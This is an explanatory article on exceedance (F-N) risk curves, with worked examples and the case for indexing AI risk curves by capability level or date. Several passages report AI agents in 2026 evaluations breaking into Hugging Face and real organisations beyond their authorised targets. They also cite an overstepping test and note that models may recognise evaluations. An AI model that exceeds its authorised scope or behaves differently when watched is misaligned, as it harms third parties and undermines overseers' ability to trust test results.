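# Risk curves indexed by capability level or date for rapidly advancing AI

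## Annual exceedance curves, criterion lines and the assumption of a constant hazard

An exceedance curve, also known as an F-N curve, shows how often accidents of different sizes happen. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. Safety regulators use these curves for chemical plants, pipelines and railways that carry dangerous goods, where the worst accidents are severe but too rare to count. They can draw a criterion line on the same graph to mark a fixed limit above which they judge the risk unacceptable.

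Annual exceedance curves suit artificial intelligence (AI) badly because a yearly frequency describes a hazard that stays roughly the same from one year to the next, whereas each new generation of AI models may change what can go wrong. One response is to index the curve, so that it holds only for AI of a stated capability level or only for a stated calendar period. The risk estimates used to draw the curve are also weak. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) called them "still highly unreliable".

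### Building the curve from scenarios

An analyst starts with a list of possible accidents and estimates how often each one happens and how many people it would kill. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing from a Dutch network of safety specialists, describes the same procedure in the official Dutch calculation, where the analyst goes through every accident scenario at the site, works out the victims in the surroundings, and plots the result.

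Here is an invented chemical storage site with five scenarios.

| Scenario (invented) | Frequency per year | Deaths | F at that death toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst loading hose | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01261 |
| Flash fire at the tanker bay | 0.002 | 5 | 0.00261 |
| Tank fire that reaches the road | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.00061 |
| Toxic cloud by day | 0.0001 | 60 | 0.00011 |
| Toxic cloud at night, wind towards the town | 0.00001 | 300 | 0.00001 |

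The last column, F(N), is the sum of the frequencies of all scenarios that kill N or more people, which makes it a running total from the bottom row up. Only the night-time cloud kills 300, so F(300) is that scenario's frequency. Both clouds kill at least 60, so F(60) is 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011. F(1) is the sum of all five frequencies, 0.01261, or about one fatal accident every 79 years. The curve is flat between the listed tolls. For example, F(50) equals F(60) because no scenario kills between 50 and 59 people. The plot is therefore a staircase that descends to the right.

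Multiplying each frequency by its number of deaths and adding the results gives an average of 0.039 deaths a year at the site, which is also the area under the staircase. A site that killed 390 people once in 10,000 years would have the same average but a very different curve. The reason to draw a curve is to show that difference.

### Criterion lines and their slopes

The usual form of a criterion line is

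F = C / N^a

where C is the frequency allowed at N = 1 and a is the steepness. Analysts plot both axes on logarithmic scales, which turns the formula into a straight line with slope −a. With a = 1, an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. With a = 2 it must be a hundred times as rare.

The exponent therefore reflects how much worse a regulator thinks it is for people to die together than separately. If a = 1 and a site's curve lies exactly on its criterion line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people and accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 contribute the same expected number of deaths per year, about 2.3 × C each. If a = 2, the larger class is allowed to contribute only a tenth as much as the smaller one. So a = 1 gives roughly equal weight to deaths however they cluster, and a higher exponent reflects aversion to large accidents. *Societal risk criteria*, an article from the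 safety consultancy Risktec, points out that a steep line favours designs that cannot kill many people at once, even if they have more small accidents.

Many diagrams have a second, lower line. Risk above the upper line is intolerable, risk below the lower line is broadly acceptable, and the operator has to reduce risk between the two as far as is reasonably practicable.

### The British point and the Dutch line

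The British limit comes from *Reducing risks, protecting people*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The limit applies to "a single major industrial activity", by which HSE means an activity whose risk is assessed as a whole, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous freight.

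HSE based this number on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, not on a theory of acceptable risk. After improvements and a discussion in Parliament, ministers deemed the risk from those installations just tolerable. HSE limits the direct use of these criteria to large industrial sites and warns that they may not suit other kinds of hazard, such as burst dams and crowd crushes. It also calls its numerical criteria guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. On its web page for the document, updated in July 2024, HSE still describes it as the account of how the agency makes decisions. However, enforcement is weaker than the word "intolerable" suggests. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites under the major accident rules, the policy is not to enforce risk reduction where the risk is purely societal, meaning that the concern is the size of the accident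 and not the danger to any one person.

Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a decree on the safety of people around hazardous sites, gives the Dutch line as frequencies of 10⁻⁵ a year for 10 or more deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 or more and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 or more. These values satisfy F = 10⁻³/N², so a = 2, and they apply per establishment. An authority that grants a permit must compare the site's risk with them in its written reasons, alongside the local population density, possible safety measures and the prospects for rescue and escape, but they were never a hard limit. The decree's binding limit is on individual risk. For homes and other vulnerable buildings near a new site, the yearly chance of death for a person who stayed there unprotected all year may not exceed one in a million.

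The Dutch government has since replaced F-N curves with maps of where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The national evaluation had found that the curves did not match how officials and citizens think about danger, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet for the emergency services, says the new planning law no longer requires a calculated curve, but authorities must still take account of the yearly chance that a group of ten or more dies. Some authorities kept the criterion line, including the province of South Holland, which is densely populated and has a lot of chemical industry. It still tests sites against the line, as a reference value and not a ceiling, under Gedeputeerde staten van Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen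 voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), in force since January 2024.

HSE supplies only one point, so comparing its criterion with the Dutch one requires assuming a slope for the line through that point. With a = 1 the line is F = 0.01/N, and with a = 2 it is F = 0.5/N². The table compares the invented storage site with both lines and with the Dutch values, in events per million years to avoid long decimals.

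| Deaths, N or more | Invented site | HSE point extended, a = 1 | HSE point extended, a = 2 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 610 | 500 | 1,250 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 110 | 200 | 200 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 10 | 33 | 5.6 | 0.011 |

The site passes at HSE's point. If the point is extended into a line with a = 1, the site fails at 20 deaths but passes at 300. With a = 2, it passes at 20 and fails at 300. It fails everywhere against the Dutch line, by a factor of 244 at 20 deaths and about 900 at 300. The site's numbers are invented, but regulators' criteria do differ widely. Risktec found that their upper lines span a factor of over 100, and thought the Dutch one restrictive enough to raise a question about its merits.

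The unit a criterion line applies to matters about as much as the line's height. The Dutch reference values for transport routes are ten times higher and apply per kilometre, as Gedeputeerde staten van Zuid-Holland set out. A 100-kilometre route exactly at the reference value for ten deaths along its whole length would have such an accident once a century on average, even though every kilometre met the value. HSE would treat a cross-country pipeline of that length as one activity with one curve. The number of sites matters too. A thousand British sites, each exactly at the limit of 1 in 5,000, would together produce an accident with 50 or more deaths every five years on average.

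### From a frequency to a hazard rate

No chemical site will operate for 5,000 years, let alone a million, so a frequency like "1 in 5,000 per year" only makes sense as a rate. The assumption of a constant hazard comes from the theory of rates.

Suppose that an accident has not happened yet. The chance that it happens in the next short interval dt is λ(t) × dt, and λ(t) is the hazard rate at time t. Let S(t) be the probability of getting to time t without an accident. To get slightly further, to t + dt, the site has to survive up to t and then survive the short interval:

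S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − λ(t) dt)

As dt shrinks, this becomes the differential equation dS/dt = −λ(t) S, with the solution S(T) = e^(−H(T)), where the cumulative hazard H(T) is the integral of the hazard rate from time 0 to T. The probability of at least one accident by time T is therefore 1 − e^(−H(T)). This derivation does not require λ to be constant.

The constant-rate Poisson process adds that requirement. Accidents arrive at the same rate λ at all times, and the numbers of accidents in non-overlapping periods are independent. The cumulative hazard over T years is then λT, and the probability of exactly k accidents is e^(−λT) (λT)^k / k!. If each scenario at a site is an independent process of this kind, those that each kill N or more people combine into another such process, whose rate F(N) is the sum of their rates. Each height on an F-N curve is therefore the hazard rate for accidents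 that kill at least N people.

The average wait between accidents is 1/λ, which engineers call the return period. HSE's limit corresponds to a return period of 5,000 years. At that rate, the chance of an accident in any single year is 1 in 5,000, no matter how long the site has gone without one. The chance of at least one accident in 5,000 years is only 63%. Over a 50-year working life, the cumulative hazard is 0.01, which gives a probability of just under 1%.

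Since F is a frequency, it can exceed one, which a probability cannot. For rare events the two nearly coincide:

| Rate per year | Probability of at least one event in the year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.00019998 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0952 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.632 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.950 | 68% |

When the rate is small, the relative gap between the rate and the yearly probability is about half the rate. At HSE's limit, the gap is too small to measure. For the thousand sites, with a combined rate of 0.2 events a year, the yearly probability is 18%, so 20% is slightly too high. At three events a year, the probability is 95%, and doubling the rate would only bring it close to 100%, so the probability is hardly informative at such rates.

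### What a constant hazard buys

With a constant hazard, the risk for next year equals the average annual risk over the past twenty years and over the next twenty, although these are different quantities in principle. For a site with a steady workload, dividing this annual risk by the annual exposure gives the risk per unit of exposure.

Regulators routinely rely on the assumption of a constant hazard. The limits that Koessler and colleagues collected are in different units. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year at the aviation limit has a yearly risk of 3 × 10⁻⁶. This conversion is valid because hour 2,900 is as dangerous as hour 1.

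A constant hazard can also be estimated from past accidents. Suppose 500 similar plants run for ten years and have one major accident. If the rate is constant and the same for all of them, the natural estimate is one accident per 5,000 plant-years. With only one accident, the estimate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per plant-year. Still, there is a single true rate to estimate. If the plants changed over the ten years, the estimate is an average over that period and may not describe any plant now running.

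A stationary hazard is one that does not change over the period the curve covers. The definition is limited to that period because no real site stays the same forever. Equipment wears out, and people move in nearby, which shifts the curve to the right even if the plant doesn't change. Regulators deal with this by recalculating the risk. HSE makes periodic review one of the conditions for tolerating a risk. Under the Staatsblad decree, an authority had to record the population density at the time of its decision and could not use risk figures that the operator had last updated more than five years earlier.

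It is reasonable to use a risk curve for five years if the hazard changes slowly. A hazard that grows by 3% a year is 16% higher after five years, which is too small a change to see on a logarithmic chart whose criterion lines are a factor of 100 apart, whereas a hazard that doubles every year is 32 times higher after the same period.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate is a separate problem from change in the rate. An analyst may be unsure whether a plant's hazard is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 per year, and a long record without accidents will then lower the analyst's estimate even though the hazard itself is constant.

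### When the rate changes

Suppose the hazard of an accident with 50 or more deaths at a depot is 10⁻⁸ per tonne handled. The depot handles 10,000 tonnes in its first year, and the volume doubles every year after that. Within each year, the accident rate is assumed to be constant.

The hazard is 0.0001 in the first year, half of HSE's limit, and 0.0512 in the tenth. The cumulative hazard over the decade is 0.1023, an average of about 0.0102 per year, and the probability of at least one accident in those ten years is 9.7%. Multiplying the first year's figure by ten would have given 0.1%. The return period based on the first year's hazard is even more misleading. It is 10,000 years, but the chance of at least one accident passes 50% before the end of year thirteen.

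So "the yearly risk" can be 0.0001, 0.0102 or 0.0512, all calculated correctly from the same facts. The first is below the British limit and the other two are far above it. An F-N diagram can plot only one of these values at N = 50, and it cannot show which calculation produced it.

Falling hazards cause the opposite problem. If a new plant's hazard starts at 0.01 a year and halves each year as the operators fix its faults, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.02. There is then a 98% chance that the accident never happens, although the first year's figure implies one about once a century, and the process has no useful return period.

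The depot's hazard per tonne did stay constant. Although the hazard changes over calendar time, the depot can be treated as an ordinary Poisson process if exposure is measured in tonnes handled, which came to 10.23 million over the decade. More generally, if an analyst can find a quantity against which the hazard is constant, the methods above work with that quantity in place of time, and the yearly risk follows from a forecast of how much of it each year will bring. The forecast makes explicit an uncertainty that was hidden when the hazard was measured against time. This approach fails if each tonne is also becoming more dangerous than the last, because the hazard per tonne is then not constant either. In that case the analyst has to say which period of the depot's history a given curve describes.

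## Does the hazard from AI change too fast for one annual curve?

The depot in the last example became more dangerous only because it handled more tonnes. People are using AI more each year too, but the models are also changing, so the hazard per use may not stay constant either. The case against drawing a single annual curve for AI has four premises:

1. AI capability rises materially within a year.
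2. Higher capability makes harm more frequent or more severe.
3. Safeguards and better defences do not cancel the rise.
4. The change in hazard is large compared with the other errors in the curve.

The evidence that capability is rising this fast is strong, at least for hacking and programming. The evidence is mixed on whether this leads to more harm and whether safeguards keep up. The size of the change matters mostly when a curve is used for more than a year.

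### How fast capability is rising

The most relevant measurements are of hacking ability, because hacking can do direct damage. They come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI gives models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

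In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is dropped from the data. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested afterwards, did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

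The latest results in this series are hard to interpret because the test is nearly too easy for the models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, AISI has few human timings for them, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

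AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and weak defences. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported the first complete solution in April 2026 and quoted AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The run counts for Zero Energy below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

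| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building the cyber range Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's models went from never solving it (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) to always solving it (GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November) in about four months. The median cost of a solution fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

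METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons on software tasks. AISI calculates from METR's data that these have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR ran into the same ceiling as AISI because most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. In November, METR published results from a larger set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none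 of the designs useful.

A more basic objection is that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work because they use neat tasks with checkable answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes this case with internal OpenAI data. The length of real tasks that the company's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR studied the company's internal work and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range about 1.3 to 3 times). However, the published study was heavily redacted, which makes it hard to check.

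Naam's objection is a good reason not to assume that anything in the real world grows at the same rate as a horizon. It gives less reason to think that capability is stable over a year, as it would roughly have to be for the hazard to be stationary. The amount of change also depends on the measure. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 and GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The four-point difference looks small, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra succeeded completely.

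### From capability to harm

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves. A model's ability to break into a network, for example, does no harm until it is used. A benchmark can indicate that a capability exists, but not how often people will use it to do harm or how bad the results will be. For cyberattacks, the paper lists several ways AI could increase harm: better odds of success at each step of an attack, more attacks in the same time, lower skill requirements for beginners, and easier coordination between steps.

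Harm need not grow in proportion to capability. For example, an attacker with a 0.5 probability of succeeding at each of five independent steps completes the whole attack 3% of the time. If AI raises the probability at each step to 0.8, the attack works 33% of the time, about ten times as often. Perfect performance at every step would then only triple the success rate. The hazard could therefore rise sharply during a period of slow benchmark gains, then level off even if those gains speed up.

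In 2026, AI agents reached real systems without anyone intending it. In July, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. These incidents show that such capabilities exist outside simulations. However, the incidents were intrusions, and an exceedance curve plots deaths.

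The best evidence that the hazard does not change that fast comes from biology. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Of the novices who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the series, against 6.6% of those who had only the internet. AI help did not detectably improve novices' ability to do the work, even though models do well on written biology tests.

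That result has two important limits. First, the percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the main outcome depends on nine successes. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Second, the trial compared AI with no AI at one moment, using models from mid-2025, but a risk curve depends on how much the hazard changes from one generation of models to the next. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the same trial with successive models.

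AI can help with planning more easily than with lab work. AISI found that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two results are compatible if what novices mainly lack is practical skill. In that case, improvements in written advice would raise the hazard only a little until models also became good at teaching that skill.

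More capable models can also be better behaved. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are the developer's own figures for a single test, and they may understate how often the newer model oversteps in real use if it can tell when it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations. Still, the accident hazard from a model's own behaviour could fall between generations while the hazard from misuse rises, so the two may need separate curves.

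### Whether safeguards and defences cancel the rise

The hazard would stay constant as capability grows only if safeguards and defences improved just fast enough to offset that growth. If they improved faster, the hazard would fall and an annual curve would overstate it. So the state of safeguards affects which way the curve moves more than whether it moves.

Zero Energy is weak evidence on this point because AISI removed most of what would normally stop an attacker. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human or AI security team was watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that some Windows protections were off, the software patches dated from before September 2026, and a router fault let the models reach internal servers without first breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's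 National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the newest models could probably break into some British organisations by themselves, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports. He also thought defenders could detect these attacks, but that this would help only if they reacted in time.

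The safeguards on a company's own models also limit the hazard only until open-weight models catch up, because anyone can download those and run them without the developer's monitoring. AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the capability AISI saw in Zero Energy. Even a perfect safeguard on closed models would then only delay the hazard by months, unless defenders used that time to fix their systems. Safeguards also do not improve with every release. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse). OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses, but according to thezvi this only partly solved the problem.

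Defenders also benefit from AI. AISI notes that they have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities, which they can repair before an attacker uses them. Nobody has measured the net effect. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, so defences do not stop everything. But we cannot tell from a few attacks whether attackers are gaining on defenders overall.

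### Why incident counts do not settle it

It might seem simpler to count incidents and see whether the number is rising. The difficulty is that a count mixes three quantities:

reported incidents = hazard per unit of use × amount of use × share of incidents that come to light

Incident counts alone can't establish whether the hazard per unit of AI use has changed. Suppose a database lists 10 incidents one year and 60 the next, and AI use tripled over the same period. If the share of incidents that became public doubled, the hazard per unit of use did not change. If that share halved, the hazard per unit of use rose by a factor of four.

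Growth in use, unlike growth in reporting, is part of the hazard in a yearly exceedance curve, because more use means more accidents per year. A rise in accidents caused by more use needs a different forecast from one caused by the models themselves.

Jackson and colleagues describe poor reporting of AI's role in incidents. Databases often record that an incident happened but not which AI tools or capabilities were involved, and the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. As AI becomes part of ordinary operations, it also gets harder to find attacks carried out without it to use as a baseline for measuring how much AI added.

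The count of 2026 incidents also depends heavily on the counting rules. The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July went back to April, so a monthly chart changes depending on whether it uses event dates or disclosure dates. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. All of these incidents happened during evaluations, so their number depends on how many evaluations developers run and how well they isolate them, neither of which is good evidence about ordinary use.

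### What a clean record can rule out

Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophic events risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened yet. The absence of such events is surprisingly weak evidence of safety, and it is even weaker if the hazard is growing.

Start with a constant hazard rate of λ events per year. The probability of no events in three years is e^(−3λ). An analyst who wants a 95% upper bound looks for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

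e^(−3λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/3 = 2.996/3 ≈ 1.0 per year

Three years without a disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one disaster per year. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no disasters in three years would have been less than 5%.

Now suppose that the hazard quadruples every year and call today's rate λ₀. The rate s years ago was λ₀ × 4^(−s), and adding this up over the past three years gives the cumulative hazard:

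H = λ₀ × (1 − 4^(−3))/ln 4 = λ₀ × 0.984/1.386 = 0.710 λ₀

The 95% bound again requires H = 2.996, so λ₀ = 2.996/0.710 ≈ 4.2 per year. The same three years without an event now allow a rate four times as high, because the hazard was much lower for most of that time. Those years provide only as much evidence about today's rate as 0.71 event-free years at that rate would.

If the quadrupling continues for another year, the expected number of events in that year could be as high as 9.1. The constant-rate bound would have been 1.0.

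Waiting for more data does not help much if the hazard grows by a factor of g each year. Extending the record further into the past adds years when the hazard was negligible, so the bound never drops below 2.996 × ln g. If the rate were constant, the bound would keep falling as the record without events got longer.

| Yearly growth in hazard | Bound on today's rate after 3 clean years | Lowest bound from any length of clean record |
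|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 times | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 2.8 times | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 4 times | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 5.9 times | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The factors of 2.8 and 5.9 are the yearly growth of AISI's cyber horizons at its two estimated doubling times. They are only examples, because there is no evidence that the rate of fatal accidents grows in proportion to the horizon. A regulator would need about 15,000 years without an accident to show from a clean record alone that a constant hazard met HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year. If the hazard is quadrupling each year, no clean record, however long, could show that it meets the limit. The regulator would need other evidence, such as a model of how accidents happen.

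### How the change compares with the other errors

An analyst could accept everything so far and still reasonably object that the curve is too uncertain for a few months' change to matter. Jackson and colleagues report that small changes in assumptions can greatly shift a model's results, and participants at the workshop hoped for at least order-of-magnitude estimates.

Suppose an estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A hazard that quadruples every year takes 1.7 years to grow tenfold. With an annual growth factor of 2.8 it takes 2.2 years, and with 5.9 it takes 1.3. Over one year of quadrupling, the average rate is only 2.2 times the starting rate. So if an analyst redraws the curve every January, ignoring growth within the year causes a smaller error than wrong inputs could. But if the same curve stays in use for five years, as the old Dutch rules allowed for a chemical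 site's risk figures, a hazard that quadruples every year ends up 1,024 times as high as the curve shows.

However, uncertainty about the inputs can push the estimate either way, whereas ignoring a steady rise always makes it too low. Many input errors also affect this year's and next year's curves alike. An analyst who overestimates the number of potential attackers by a factor of five will probably do so in both years, and the error then cancels in the ratio between the two curves. That ratio may therefore be better known than the height of either curve.

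In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), written in December, Haigh tells organisations that AI progress "changes the risk calculus". Engadget reports that the NCSC advises treating any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, even though some of those analyses were less than a year old.

### Static models and the cost of adding time

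Most current models of AI risk are static. According to Jackson and colleagues, these models depict a likely line of attack against an assumed set of defences at one moment, but attackers and defenders both change their methods from month to month. The workshop paper warns that one representative attack might not cover "the annual risk landscape, let alone a multi-year forecast".

One remedy is to build time into the model. Many risk models are networks in which each node stands for a variable, such as the number of attackers or the chance that a defender notices them. A modeller can give each node a separate value for each period, or add rules for how defenders respond to attacks. Jackson and colleagues say this is technically feasible but substantially increases the number of parameters and the uncertainty.

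The modelling work grows quickly because parameters are often correlated. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be correlated. With a separate copy of each parameter for every month of the year, there would be 120 parameters and 7,140 pairs. Most current models treat parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A modeller could instead assume that everything grows at one common rate, which adds only one parameter, but the results would depend heavily on that rate, which nobody knows well.

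The alternative is to keep the model static and replace it often. Workshop participants did not agree on how often, but they generally thought new evidence should trigger an update, rather than the calendar alone. Plausible triggers include the release of a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result, or the failure of a core assumption. Some participants worried that too few people work on risk models and evaluations to keep up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a team that updated its risk model for each release would have had about ten weeks to finish one revision before starting the next.

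## Risk curves tied to a capability level

A risk modeller needs to redraw a curve that holds for a stated capability level only when an AI model exceeds that level or the other stated conditions change. Nobody appears to have published a full set of such F-N curves. The definition below is a worked illustration, though most of its parts come from published risk models.

### The conditional curve

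The curve is written

F(N | c, s, a, d)

and is an ordinary F-N curve that holds only under four stated conditions. The letter c is the capability of the AI, s is the safeguards its developers apply, a is who has access to it and how much they use it, and d is the state of defences outside the AI, such as software patches, vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. With all four fixed, an analyst can again treat the hazard as stationary.

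The curve splits into two factors:

F(N | c, s, a, d) = λ(c, s, a, d) × P(D ≥ N | event, c, s, a, d)

Here λ is the number of harmful events per year, D is the number of deaths in one event, and the second factor is the probability that an event kills at least N people. The analyst first has to decide what counts as an event. If an event means an attack that kills at least ten people, the second factor equals 1 at N = 10, so λ is the height of the curve at ten deaths.

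In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the same split, which they take from insurance. In their basic model, events follow a Poisson process with a constant rate, and each causes a loss drawn independently from a single distribution. The events with losses above a given size then form another Poisson process, whose rate is the product above. They stress that nobody can specify the loss distribution without knowing something about what could go wrong, and that nobody has imagined many of the possible harms from AI. A more capable model can add scenarios to an analyst's list as well as change those already on it, so a curve built from such a list may be too low.

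*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks misuse down further into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The product of the first three is λ. If 100 groups each make one attempt per decade, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, λ is 100 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.001 events per year.

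This method comes close to a capability-conditional curve, because experts estimate the factors at several levels of AI capability. But its results are not F-N curves. When Murray and colleagues apply it to hacking, they measure dollars of damage per year, not deaths per event. The spread in their results reflects the experts' uncertainty about average values, not how much events vary in severity. They warn that this probably underestimates the total when rare, extreme events matter most, and recommend modelling those separately.

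*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has a formula closer to an exceedance curve. For harms that have no price, the formula multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure causes harm, and the probability that the harm reaches a stated level. *R-BED* describes its basic loss formula as a conditional identity, not a validated forecasting model. The same caution applies to the two factors of F, because the equation is true by definition and so is no evidence that its inputs are right.

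### Three ways capability can move the curve

Suppose that, without AI, attacks that kill ten or more people happen once in 1,000 years, and that attacks become ten times as rare with each tenfold increase in deaths. The table compares this invented baseline with three possible effects of AI, in events per million years.

| Deaths, N or more | Baseline | Up: ten times as many events | Right: ten times as many deaths per event | Flatter slope |
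|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 32 |

The curve moves up if AI lets more people attack or makes their attempts more likely to succeed. It moves right if every attack kills more people. It flattens if AI makes the worst outcomes a larger share of all attacks, so the frequency falls more slowly as N rises. In the table, this flattening is a drop in the curve's exponent from 1 to 0.5.

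All three changes multiply the frequency at 1,000 deaths by ten, so an estimate at a single death toll can't show which change has happened. At 10,000 deaths, the frequency is three times as high in the last column as in the two before it, and the difference grows at higher death tolls. With the flatter slope, each tenfold range of deaths adds about 3.2 times as much to the expected deaths per year as the range below it, rather than the same amount.

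Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) gives an example of the upward movement. In his model, AI that coaches people through laboratory work and attack planning makes an epidemic more likely but does not change the range of possible death tolls if one takes off. The curve for insurance losses may be getting flatter. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that AI incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. This does not establish that the curve for deaths is also getting flatter.

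### Choosing a capability index

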